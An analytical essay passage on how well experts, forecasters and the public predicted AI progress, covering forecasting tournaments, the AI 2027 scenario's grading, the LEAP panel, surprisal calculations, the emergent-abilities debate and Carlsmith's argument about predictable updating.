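Forecasters did not underestimate AI in every contest. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined forecasts on a set of questions that the foundation Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. For each of these, he checked where the result fell in the percentiles of the crowd's forecast. The results were spread evenly across the percentiles, as they should be if the crowd has no bias.

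That evenness came from errors that cancelled out. The crowd had underestimated scores on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of papers on AI topics. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but this could have been chance. The overestimates tended to be large, with results falling below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th.

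Prieto doubts that some of these measures have much to do with AI. The questions on computing power, for example, included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. The crowd also wasn't very good at the questions. Its average score was 0.70, compared with the site's average of 2.17 for comparable questions. A forecaster who spread probability evenly over the whole range would score 0. The crowd did only a little better than that, so a result that surprised it may not have been hard to predict.

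A later test used people who were following AI closely. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its followers to forecast AI progress over the coming year, and 421 did. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that most were early in their careers and expected a great deal from AI. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in the field, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, 17 years earlier than the date from Grace's 2023 survey.

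| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
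| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Epoch considers the benchmark forecasts mostly right, except for Cybench. That judgement is a little generous, because Epoch made it when the OSWorld result stood at 66.3%. Epoch has since corrected the result to 72.6%, more than 12 points above the forecast.

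The near-perfect median on FrontierMath was partly luck, because it combined two groups that erred in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which had raised the record from 2% to about 25% in the company's own tests. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it.

Respondents missed most badly on revenue. Some of the gap came from the survey, which gave an out-of-date starting figure; the true one at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8 times. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

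The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from medium to high for its models' ability to help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but OpenAI did raise it. Many forecasters had argued that models wouldn't be able to invent truly new threats. They were apparently right, but under OpenAI's rules a model qualified for the high rating if it could give meaningful help to someone with basic training.

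Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained the answer, with an average of 81%. On revenue, only 58% did.

This is much better than *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) would lead one to expect. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had asked readers of his website to answer 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 with ranges they were 90% sure of. It's too early to grade most of the answers, but he could already show that many will be wrong. For one question, readers predicted how AI would rank against the human participants in a programming contest. Anyone could have answered "0 to 100%", but the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at least half of them will be wrong whatever the result. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who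 expected AGI soon and among those who thought language models useless.

Both findings can be true. AI Digest's respondents forecast one year ahead on benchmarks with a visible trend, and only about a third of them filled in the optional ranges. Carlini asked about events two to five years away.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Cotra came third among AI Digest's 421 forecasters. In Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before the o3 announcement. She had expected AI revenue to reach about $17 billion, but it reached roughly $30.5 billion. She notes that people are usually thought to make the opposite mistakes, underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating how useful AI will be in practice.

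*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contains a similar mixture. In it, AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people during 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland said in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. The scenario also included far more detail than anyone could expect to get right.

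In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the first year of its AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts real progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, to about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. AI seemed to be speeding up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of the initial speedup.

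The team got 65% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but nearly half of those predictions concern computing power. Even a single benchmark score can be disputed. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, lists the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, at 80% on SWE-bench Verified instead of 74.5%, and describes the prediction as remarkably close.

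By August 2026 the team had raised its estimate of the pace of real events to about 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) tracks the scenario authors' median dates for an AI that can do any coding task the best human engineers at AI companies do, but faster and more cheaply. Three of the authors, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025, and those two moved theirs earlier again in the first months of 2026.

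Cotra's errors changed direction too. In January 2026 she forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete, but within weeks she had abandoned that forecast as too low. The post containing the forecast also listed ten other tasks. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing five of them by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of managing the five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her assessment, as of 13 August, that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

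Mathematics was furthest ahead. Several AI systems had got perfect scores at that summer's IMO, which included solving the hardest problem, one of her 80% tasks. She thought AI had also met, in spirit, a 20% task, producing work fit for a top mathematics journal, though others doubted it could write the paper clearly enough. Games were a bit ahead and video was roughly on schedule. AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and she couldn't tell whether it could manage a child's birthday party.

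Her stated probabilities may still turn out to be sound. They implied that AI would manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones, and in August that looked like a plausible final count. She had mainly misjudged how early in the year AI would manage some of them. Her scoring is also rough, because she delegated much of it to two AI models. She also points out that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

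### Who was surprised, and in which direction

| Forecasters | Faster or greater than they expected | Slower or smaller than they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021, for 2022 | MATH, MMLU, video recognition | Resistance to doctored images |
| XPT, 2022 | MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the IMO, especially for superforecasters | Green hydrogen, carbon capture |
| Metaculus, questions resolved by 2023 | Benchmarks | Computing power, number of papers |
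| AI Digest, for 2025 | Cybench, OSWorld, revenue, help with weapons | SWE-bench Verified, public concern |
| Cotra, for 2025 | Revenue, FrontierMath | Most other benchmarks, public concern |
| *AI 2027*, for 2025 | OpenAI's revenue | SWE-bench Verified |
| Cotra, for 2026 (by August) | Software tasks, mathematics, games | None clearly |

The large surprises about benchmarks came mostly from forecasts that generalists made in 2021 and 2022. Suppose a reader at the end of 2024 had concluded from those forecasts that forecasters always underestimate progress, and had raised all five of AI Digest's benchmark forecasts by ten points (or by 0.1 on RE-Bench). Her forecasts would have been more accurate than the originals on Cybench and OSWorld but less accurate on the other three. Raising the revenue forecast would have made it more accurate.

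Anyone who followed these contests had a warning before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Steinhardt published the first results in July, more than four months earlier, and they showed language models far ahead of what paid forecasters had thought likely. Readers of that post could still have been surprised by ChatGPT, but they had more warning than the forecasters had in June.

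## Finding what the public expected and comparing it with experts

Probably very few of ChatGPT's early users had read Steinhardt's post or the AI Impacts surveys. It is harder to find out what they expected than what experts expected, because hardly anyone asks the public for forecasts and then checks how accurate they were. The evidence comes from fiction, newspaper archives, opinion polls and, since 2025, a panel in which members of the public answer the same questions as experts.

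### Fiction and newspapers

In Roald Dahl's story "The Great Automatic Grammatizator", published in 1953, an engineer builds a machine that writes short stories and novels. By the end it is producing at least half of all the fiction published in English. Ordinary readers could therefore imagine machine-written prose almost 70 years before ChatGPT, but the story doesn't tell us whether Dahl thought anyone would build such a machine, still less when. Even a story with a date in it is weak evidence. The talking computer HAL belongs to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but writers choose a year to suit the plot, and audiences can enjoy the film without believing the date. Fiction can show only that an advance was imaginable. (It may also affect how likely people think an advance is, which is a separate question.)

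Newspapers are a better record of what people were told to expect. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied New York Times coverage from 1986 to 2016. They paid crowd workers to rate passages that mentioned AI, including how optimistic or pessimistic each one was. Coverage rose sharply after 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout. Hopes for AI in healthcare and education became more common, and so did worries about jobs, ethics and loss of control.

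So by 2016, a regular reader of the newspaper had seen more and more coverage of AI for years, most of it hopeful. But a hopeful article might be about a product already on sale or something imagined for 2050, so we can't turn its tone into a probability. The study also measures what journalists wrote, and readers may have believed little of it.

### Polls that ask for a date

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. The median respondent gave such machines a 54% chance of existing by 2028. The researchers Grace had surveyed two years earlier gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2061. HLMI is a stricter standard, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 33-year difference.

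Later polls also found short timelines. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI, surveyed 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023 as a supplement to its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. According to *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, AIMS respondents' median predictions were two years for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, reports that the institute ran another wave in 2025 but gives no newer timelines.

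The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Want Regulation or Prohibition of Superhuman AI* reports that 49% of those surveyed expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. The institute campaigns for limits on such systems, and it calls 49% a majority, although that is slightly less than half.

The polling company Ipsos asks about daily life instead of dates. It has asked people in many countries whether AI will profoundly change their daily lives in the next three to five years, and whether it has done so in the past three to five. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents the results for 2022 to 2025. The predictions from 2022 and the recollections from 2025 cover roughly the same years, so comparing them could give a crude indication of whether AI outran popular expectations. It would be crude because people who agree that their lives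 will change profoundly may have very different changes in mind.

### The same questions for experts and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey its members about once a month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three surveys. In total, 339 experts completed at least one of them: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

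Unlike an ordinary pollster, the institute gives LEAP panelists background information and, where possible, the current value of whatever they are forecasting. It also rewards them for accuracy on questions it can check, using proper scoring rules. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29.

The experts who took part differed somewhat from those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited, and 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources where they do the most good, compared with 14%. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this and found that the weighting made little difference. Turnout also varies. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022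 members of the public.

Murphy and colleagues compared the public with experts on 68 forecasts for which it was clear which direction meant more AI progress. The public expected less progress in 71% of them and more in 21%, and the difference was not statistically significant in 9%. The 68 forecasts are not independent, because they came from only 14 questions, with each year and each percentile counted separately.

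The typical gap was modest. Murphy and colleagues measured it with Cliff's δ, which compares every expert with every member of the public:

δ = P(expert predicts more progress) − P(member of the public predicts more progress)

The average was 0.16. If there were no ties, this would mean that a randomly chosen expert expected more progress than a randomly chosen member of the public 58% of the time and less 42% of the time. Many members of the public expected faster progress than many experts did.

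On some questions, though, the medians were far apart. Experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, compared with 10% for the public. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, experts expected the best score to reach 75% by the end of 2030, compared with 50% for the public. The best score rose from 29% in August 2025 to 40.7% by the end of that year, so the public's forecast left less than ten points of progress for the next five years.

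The superforecasters complicate the picture, because they sometimes expected less than the public:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Capacity of the world's largest class of data centres, 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
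| Three companies with at most five employees each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

To check whether careless answers explained the public's forecasts of slower progress, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in earlier studies with those who had not. Neither group consistently expected more progress than the other.

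### Forecasts that events overtook

In the fourth wave of its survey, held between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the top score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030.

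The gap between the experts' forecast and the result looks less dramatic when counted in problems. A commenter under the institute's post pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, and that each of the four best models at the time of the question had solved one. The experts' 14% therefore amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Together, the four earlier models had already solved three different problems, or 20% of the set. The experts' forecast was still clearly too low, but a few problems either way would have changed the gap a good deal.

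The last two rows of the table come from the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. They concern the length of the software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human. Cotra had forecast the same thing for a success rate of about 50%. When the survey opened, the record measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that this nearly matched what experts and superforecasters had forecast for the end of the year. It had already passed the public's forecast of three hours.

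The groups differ much more about what happens next. The public expected AI to take more than a decade to go from 3.1 hours to eight. One expert in an earlier wave had written that METR's results implied growth of four to ten times a year, and Murphy and colleagues thought the real rate was probably in that range. At the slower end, AI would go from 3.1 hours to eight in about eight months, reaching eight early in 2027. All three groups must have expected a marked slowdown, or doubted that the trend would carry over to 80% success.

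The public also changed its forecasts least. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On its scale, 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The average forecast rose by 0.39 to 7.89 among superforecasters, by 0.20 to 8.06 among experts, and by only 0.07 to 7.25 among the public. People whose expectations hardly change in a year of rapid progress are likely to be surprised again, though the small change could also mean they doubt such progress will matter much.

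### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

One LEAP result seemed not to fit this pattern. Murphy and colleagues described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and writes Pulitzer-worthy novels. The paper originally reported that the public gave this scenario a 26% chance and the experts 23%.

Critics objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. In it, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, makes songs as good as a major record label's, and controls household robots that can make coffee. Anyone who expected less had to choose "slow" anyway, and the name may have led people to treat that much progress as the minimum. A coauthor replied that respondents were told to pick the best overall match, and that some thought the slow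 scenario had already come true.

The other objection was more damaging. The institute hadn't asked how likely each scenario was. It had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. Suppose one person is certain that 24% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 20% chance of a world in which 80% choose it, and otherwise expects 10% to. Her expected share is

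0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%

They give the same answer, although one is sure that "rapid" won't win a majority and the other gives it a one in five chance.

The institute accepted this point in late 2025 and reworded the paper and its online summary to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The author who had replied to the critics defended the question itself, because the institute can score and reward forecasts of the panel's later verdict.

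After this correction, the result is little evidence of whether the public expects rapid progress. The public predicts that slightly more panelists will choose "rapid" than the experts predict, which may reflect a belief about the panel more than about AI. People with no strong opinion may also divide their answer fairly evenly among the three options, which would pull it towards 33%. Either way, a difference of three percentage points is a weak exception to the general finding.

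Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says the institute's blog post on a different wave, which asked when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting, left out nuance in the full report. Good Judgment maintains the pool of superforecasters, so it has an interest in how that question is reported, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

### Why polls and panels seem to disagree

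The typical American in the polls expects human-level AI within about five years, but the typical member of the public in LEAP doesn't expect AI to reliably do a day's work for a software expert until 2037. One person would struggle to believe both, since human-level AI should be able to do a day's programming.

Much of the conflict probably comes from definitions. The LEAP question specified a kind of task, a length and a success rate. "Human-level AI" is much vaguer, and someone who has watched a chatbot write a decent poem may feel that such AI is close. When the institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI, it defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100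 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, their median forecast for the year was 2050. The respondents who thought AGI was two years away almost certainly had a less demanding definition in mind.

Many people also have no opinion about when AI will reach a given level until an interviewer asks. The AIMS medians look like answers made up on the spot. They are small round numbers, and they put human-level AI and superintelligence in the same year, with AGI three years earlier. Many respondents probably drew no firm distinction between the terms, although a person could believe in this order if they expected AI to become general before it became good at everything, and then to improve very fast. In the main AIMS survey of 2023, one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, which also suggests that many people use such words loosely.

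LEAP gives people more information, which can also influence their answers. Someone who reads that the current record is 1.5 hours may settle on three hours, while someone who sees no starting figure might give almost any number. This could explain why LEAP forecasts are more cautious than poll answers, but it can't easily explain why the public is more cautious than the experts within LEAP, because the institute gives both groups the same information. The two forms of Grace's question showed that wording affects specialists as well.

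The samples differ too. LEAP recruited its public panel largely from people who had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier projects on an online research platform. The team later invited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended at high school, then weighted the answers to match the US population on age, sex, race, income, education and party.

Weighting by demographics may not be enough to make a sample's answers representative. Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* compared a nationally representative sample with one from Prolific, another online research platform. The Prolific users were more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI, and they saw less risk in it even after the institute allowed for demographic differences.

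There are signs of something similar in LEAP. In its eighth wave, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. When the Pew Research Center asked nearly the same question in 2024, for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 56% of its experts but only 17% of the public gave a positive answer. The more likely explanation for the public's higher figure in LEAP seems to be that people who enjoy long surveys about the future think better of AI than other people do. Public opinion may instead have improved between the two surveys, but the experts' answers barely changed.

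We can't tell from this whether a more typical sample would have given earlier or later dates. People can dislike AI because they expect it soon, or ignore it because they think it is far away. Definitions and improvised answers seem to explain the gap in dates better, but not completely. LEAP's question about AI's effect on society was also somewhat vague, yet the public still gave a lower forecast than the experts.

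### What "popular circles expected it" can mean

Novels and newspapers had made talking machines familiar before ChatGPT, and someone who claims that the public expected ChatGPT may mean only that. This familiarity has no bearing on whether people were right to be surprised in November 2022.

The claim could also rest on a poll. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe's median respondent thought machines would more likely than not outperform the typical worker at almost everything by 2028. That appears much bolder than the AI researchers' forecast. But respondents had forecast only the end point and hadn't said what they expected machines to do by 2022. A person could have given that answer and still been amazed in 2022 by a chatbot that wrote passable essays, especially if she had thought about the question only briefly and never returned to it.

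Claims about specific tasks need evidence like LEAP's, which didn't exist before 2025. Even with such evidence, "the public" is a loose term for people who disagree widely. The middle half of the public's forecasts for self-driving cars' share of ride-hailing trips in 2030 ran from 5% to 29%. If the share turns out to be 25%, a newspaper will be able to find people who expected that, and many more who expected about half as much or less.

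## Working out how surprising the event should have been

A forecast made before the event lets us calculate how much surprise the event deserved. *Surprisal* expresses this in bits:

surprisal = log₂(1/p)

Here p is the stated probability of what happened. An event given a 50% probability has a surprisal of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin landing heads. Each halving of the probability adds a bit, so an event with a surprisal of 5 bits is as surprising as five heads in a row.

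The probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute published for its 2022 tournament convert as follows:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 3.4 bits | 2.2 bits |
| Score reached on MMLU | 3.8 bits | 2.0 bits |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 2.3 bits | 1.2 bits |
| Gold-medal performance at the IMO | 5.4 bits | 3.5 bits |

The superforecasters had given the gold medal a 2.3% chance, so it should have surprised them slightly more than a coin landing heads five times in a row. The experts had given it 8.6% and should have been less surprised. Traders on a prediction market put it at 45% at one point, and for someone who had adopted that estimate, the surprise was only 1.2 bits.

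Bits can be added when events are independent. The superforecasters' column adds up to 15 bits, or about one chance in 32,000, and the experts' to 9 bits, or about one in 500. These totals are too high, because better language models raised all four results together. If a gold medal had guaranteed the other three results, all four together would have been as likely as the gold medal alone, which is 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the experts. The right totals lie between these figures and the sums.

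When a milestone arrives early, the p used to measure surprise should be the chance that it would arrive by that date, not in that particular month.

### Turning a median date into a chance

Surveys often give only a median date. The simplest way to get a probability from one is to assume that the milestone has the same chance of arriving in every year that it has not yet arrived. It then behaves like a radioactive atom with a half-life. If the median is m years away, the chance that the milestone is still unmet is a half after m years and a quarter after 2m, so

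P(within t years) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

The researchers surveyed in 2022 had put the five milestones that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT four, five, five, nine and ten years away. He counts three months between the survey and the chatbot. A milestone four years away had a chance of 1 − 2^(−0.25/4), or 4.2%, of arriving in that time, and one ten years away had 1.7%. (The gap was closer to four months, which would make them 5.6% and 2.3%.)

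A constant yearly chance is often a poor assumption. If a task needs several advances that nobody has made yet, its yearly chance should start low and rise. We can check the assumption if a survey also asked for the 10% and 90% dates. Under a constant chance, the 10% date falls at 0.15 times the median and the 90% date at 3.3 times. The median for the history essay was seven years in 2016, which would put these dates at about one year and 23 years. The respondents said two years and 15, so they thought a very early or very late arrival less likely than a constant chance implies.

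A small change to the formula fits their answers well:

P(within t years) = 1 − 2^(−(t/m)^1.5)

This gives 10% after two years and 89% after fifteen. If the 2022 panel spread its probability in the same way, the milestone four years away had a 1.1% chance of arriving within three months, and the one ten years away had a 0.3% chance. The simple formula therefore probably understates how surprising ChatGPT was on the panel's forecasts. It can also overstate surprise. A forecaster with a ten-year median who saw a 10% chance in the first six months would, on a curve of the same kind, give about 6.6% for the first three months.

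### How many surprises a good forecaster should expect

Suppose that 32 milestones are independent and a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each a 10% chance of arriving early. She should expect about three (32 × 0.1) to arrive early, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³², or 97%. A newspaper could make her look like a bad forecaster by writing about those three and leaving out the other 29. Eight or more early arrivals would be a fair reason to doubt her calibration, since a calibrated forecaster would see that many only about 1% of the time.

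Correlation makes extreme results more common without changing the average. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a general breakthrough. Each milestone has a 55% chance of arriving early if the breakthrough happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Each milestone still has a 10% chance overall, because 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%. But the chance of eight or more early arrivals is now about 10%, and the chance of at least one has fallen from 97% to 83%. A calibrated forecaster can therefore still have a terrible year in which most of her errors have one cause.

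The 2022 survey is harder to excuse, but the strength of the case against its panel depends heavily on how the milestones are graded. Three of the 32 milestones had been reached before the survey began. If each of the other 29 had a median of five years, the most common answer, it had a 3.4% chance of arriving within three months. One arrival would have been normal. The chance of five or more was about 0.3% if the milestones were independent. Correlation between them would raise that figure, and so would stricter grading. Excluding the three ChatGPT milestones whose grading is most doubtful leaves two arrivals, and the chance of two or more was 26%.

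### When the group is right and its members are surprised

A group's median forecast can be right while many of its members are very surprised. For example, five forecasters might give medians of one, two, five, twenty and fifty years for a milestone that arrives after five years, matching the group's median. If each forecaster assumed a constant yearly chance, the one who said fifty years gave the milestone a 7% chance of arriving by then, and the one who said one year gave it a 3% chance of taking that long.

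Real panels disagree this much. In Adamczewski's analysis of the 2023 survey, the middle half of the experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. If it came by then, at least a quarter of them would face 6.6 bits of surprise or more, and another quarter 0.7 bits or less. So a journalist who calls one expert may reach someone who didn't expect the event, even if the panel's median forecast was that it would happen.

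### Why trends are easier to forecast than abilities

The researchers surveyed in 2016 judged the overall pace of AI well but were poor at predicting which tasks AI would master first. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes a property of language models that makes this kind of error likely. A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text. Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), so they can forecast a larger model's loss before training it. But a particular ability can appear abruptly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% for the version with 13 billion parameters and 80% for the one with 175 billion.

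Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. They also point out that nobody may know about an ability until somebody tries it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that they could get it to discuss any topic. Such discoveries can surprise users long after a model's training ends.

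*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example is Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at its largest size, which led its developers to suggest that the model's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM, with about three times as many parameters, later beat chance without the design change they had proposed.

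### The dispute over whether the jumps are real

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that the jumps come mostly from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p. If the digits are independent (they aren't quite, as the paper admits), the whole answer is right with probability p⁵:

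| Chance of getting each digit right | Answers entirely right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The first and last columns change at a steady rate, but the middle one shoots up. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong symbols, the sudden improvement became gradual. Using more test questions, they found that the small models had been above chance all along. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing ways of scoring.

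Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the small models' loss was improving while their scores stayed near chance. But they couldn't predict from this at what size the scores would start to rise.

Partial credit also has problems. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They add that performance on a few tasks, including modular arithmetic, jumps even with partial credit. Some thresholds also don't depend on scoring. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the usual design for language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. It is unclear how many useful abilities resemble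 that problem.

Two newer studies that Berti and colleagues review complicate both positions. Sun and Wang examined thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found gradual, uneven curves with no sharp transition. But pooling so many different models could hide jumps that occur at a different size in each family. Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of the same small models from different random starting points. Near the critical size, the copies fell into two clusters, one that had learned the task and one that hadn't. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with size, but any single copy could land in either cluster. If large models behave the same way, a developer could at best forecast the probability that the next one will have an ability.

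The dispute matters less for judging surprise than it might seem. Someone who needs correct sums has little use for an answer with four of its five digits right. If she saw only the share of fully correct answers, a jump from 3% to 59% would reasonably surprise her, even if the underlying improvement was steady. A researcher who had measured the chance of getting each digit right would have had much less reason to be surprised. The more apparent jumps Schaeffer and colleagues can explain this way, the more surprise better measurement could have prevented.

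The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, expects investment to keep driving progress through 2030. It also reports substantial uncertainty about which new capabilities will appear, and says that they "sometimes emerge unpredictably". A person who agrees with both points should expect new abilities to appear and to be surprised by some of them.

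### Carlsmith's argument about foreseeable alarm

The calculations so far start with a stated probability and work out how much surprise it justifies. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* does the reverse, using the reaction a person expects to have later to test the probability she states now. The essay is about "doom", an existential catastrophe caused by AI whose goals conflict with ours, but the reasoning applies to any forecast.

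He had noticed that many people became much more worried about doom whenever a better model came out. That makes sense if the model was better than they expected, but otherwise they already had the information and should have been worried before.

The rule behind this is that a coherent forecaster's present probability equals the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her probability today should be

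0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

If she says 10% today, she is contradicting herself, and in principle somebody could take her money. Suppose she believes that a scary GPT-6 would raise her estimate only to 20%. She agrees that, if such a model appears, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, because she expects to value the ticket at $20. The model arrives, her estimate rises to 50%, and she has to sell the ticket for $30 when she now values it at $50.

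The same rule limits the chance a forecaster can give to a large rise in her own probability. If her probability is p and she has a chance q of later reaching x times p, her average future probability is at least q × xp, even if it falls to zero otherwise. That average has to equal p, so q can't exceed 1/x. She should never give more than a 50% chance that her probability will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. In 2022, a superforecaster who gave the IMO gold 2.3% should have seen at most a 5% chance of her forecast ever rising to the traders' 45%.

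Carlsmith noticed that his own estimates broke the rule. In 2021 he had put the chance of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply that he would put the chance of doom at only 8% if such systems arrived. But when he imagined facing machines that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

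### Objections to the argument

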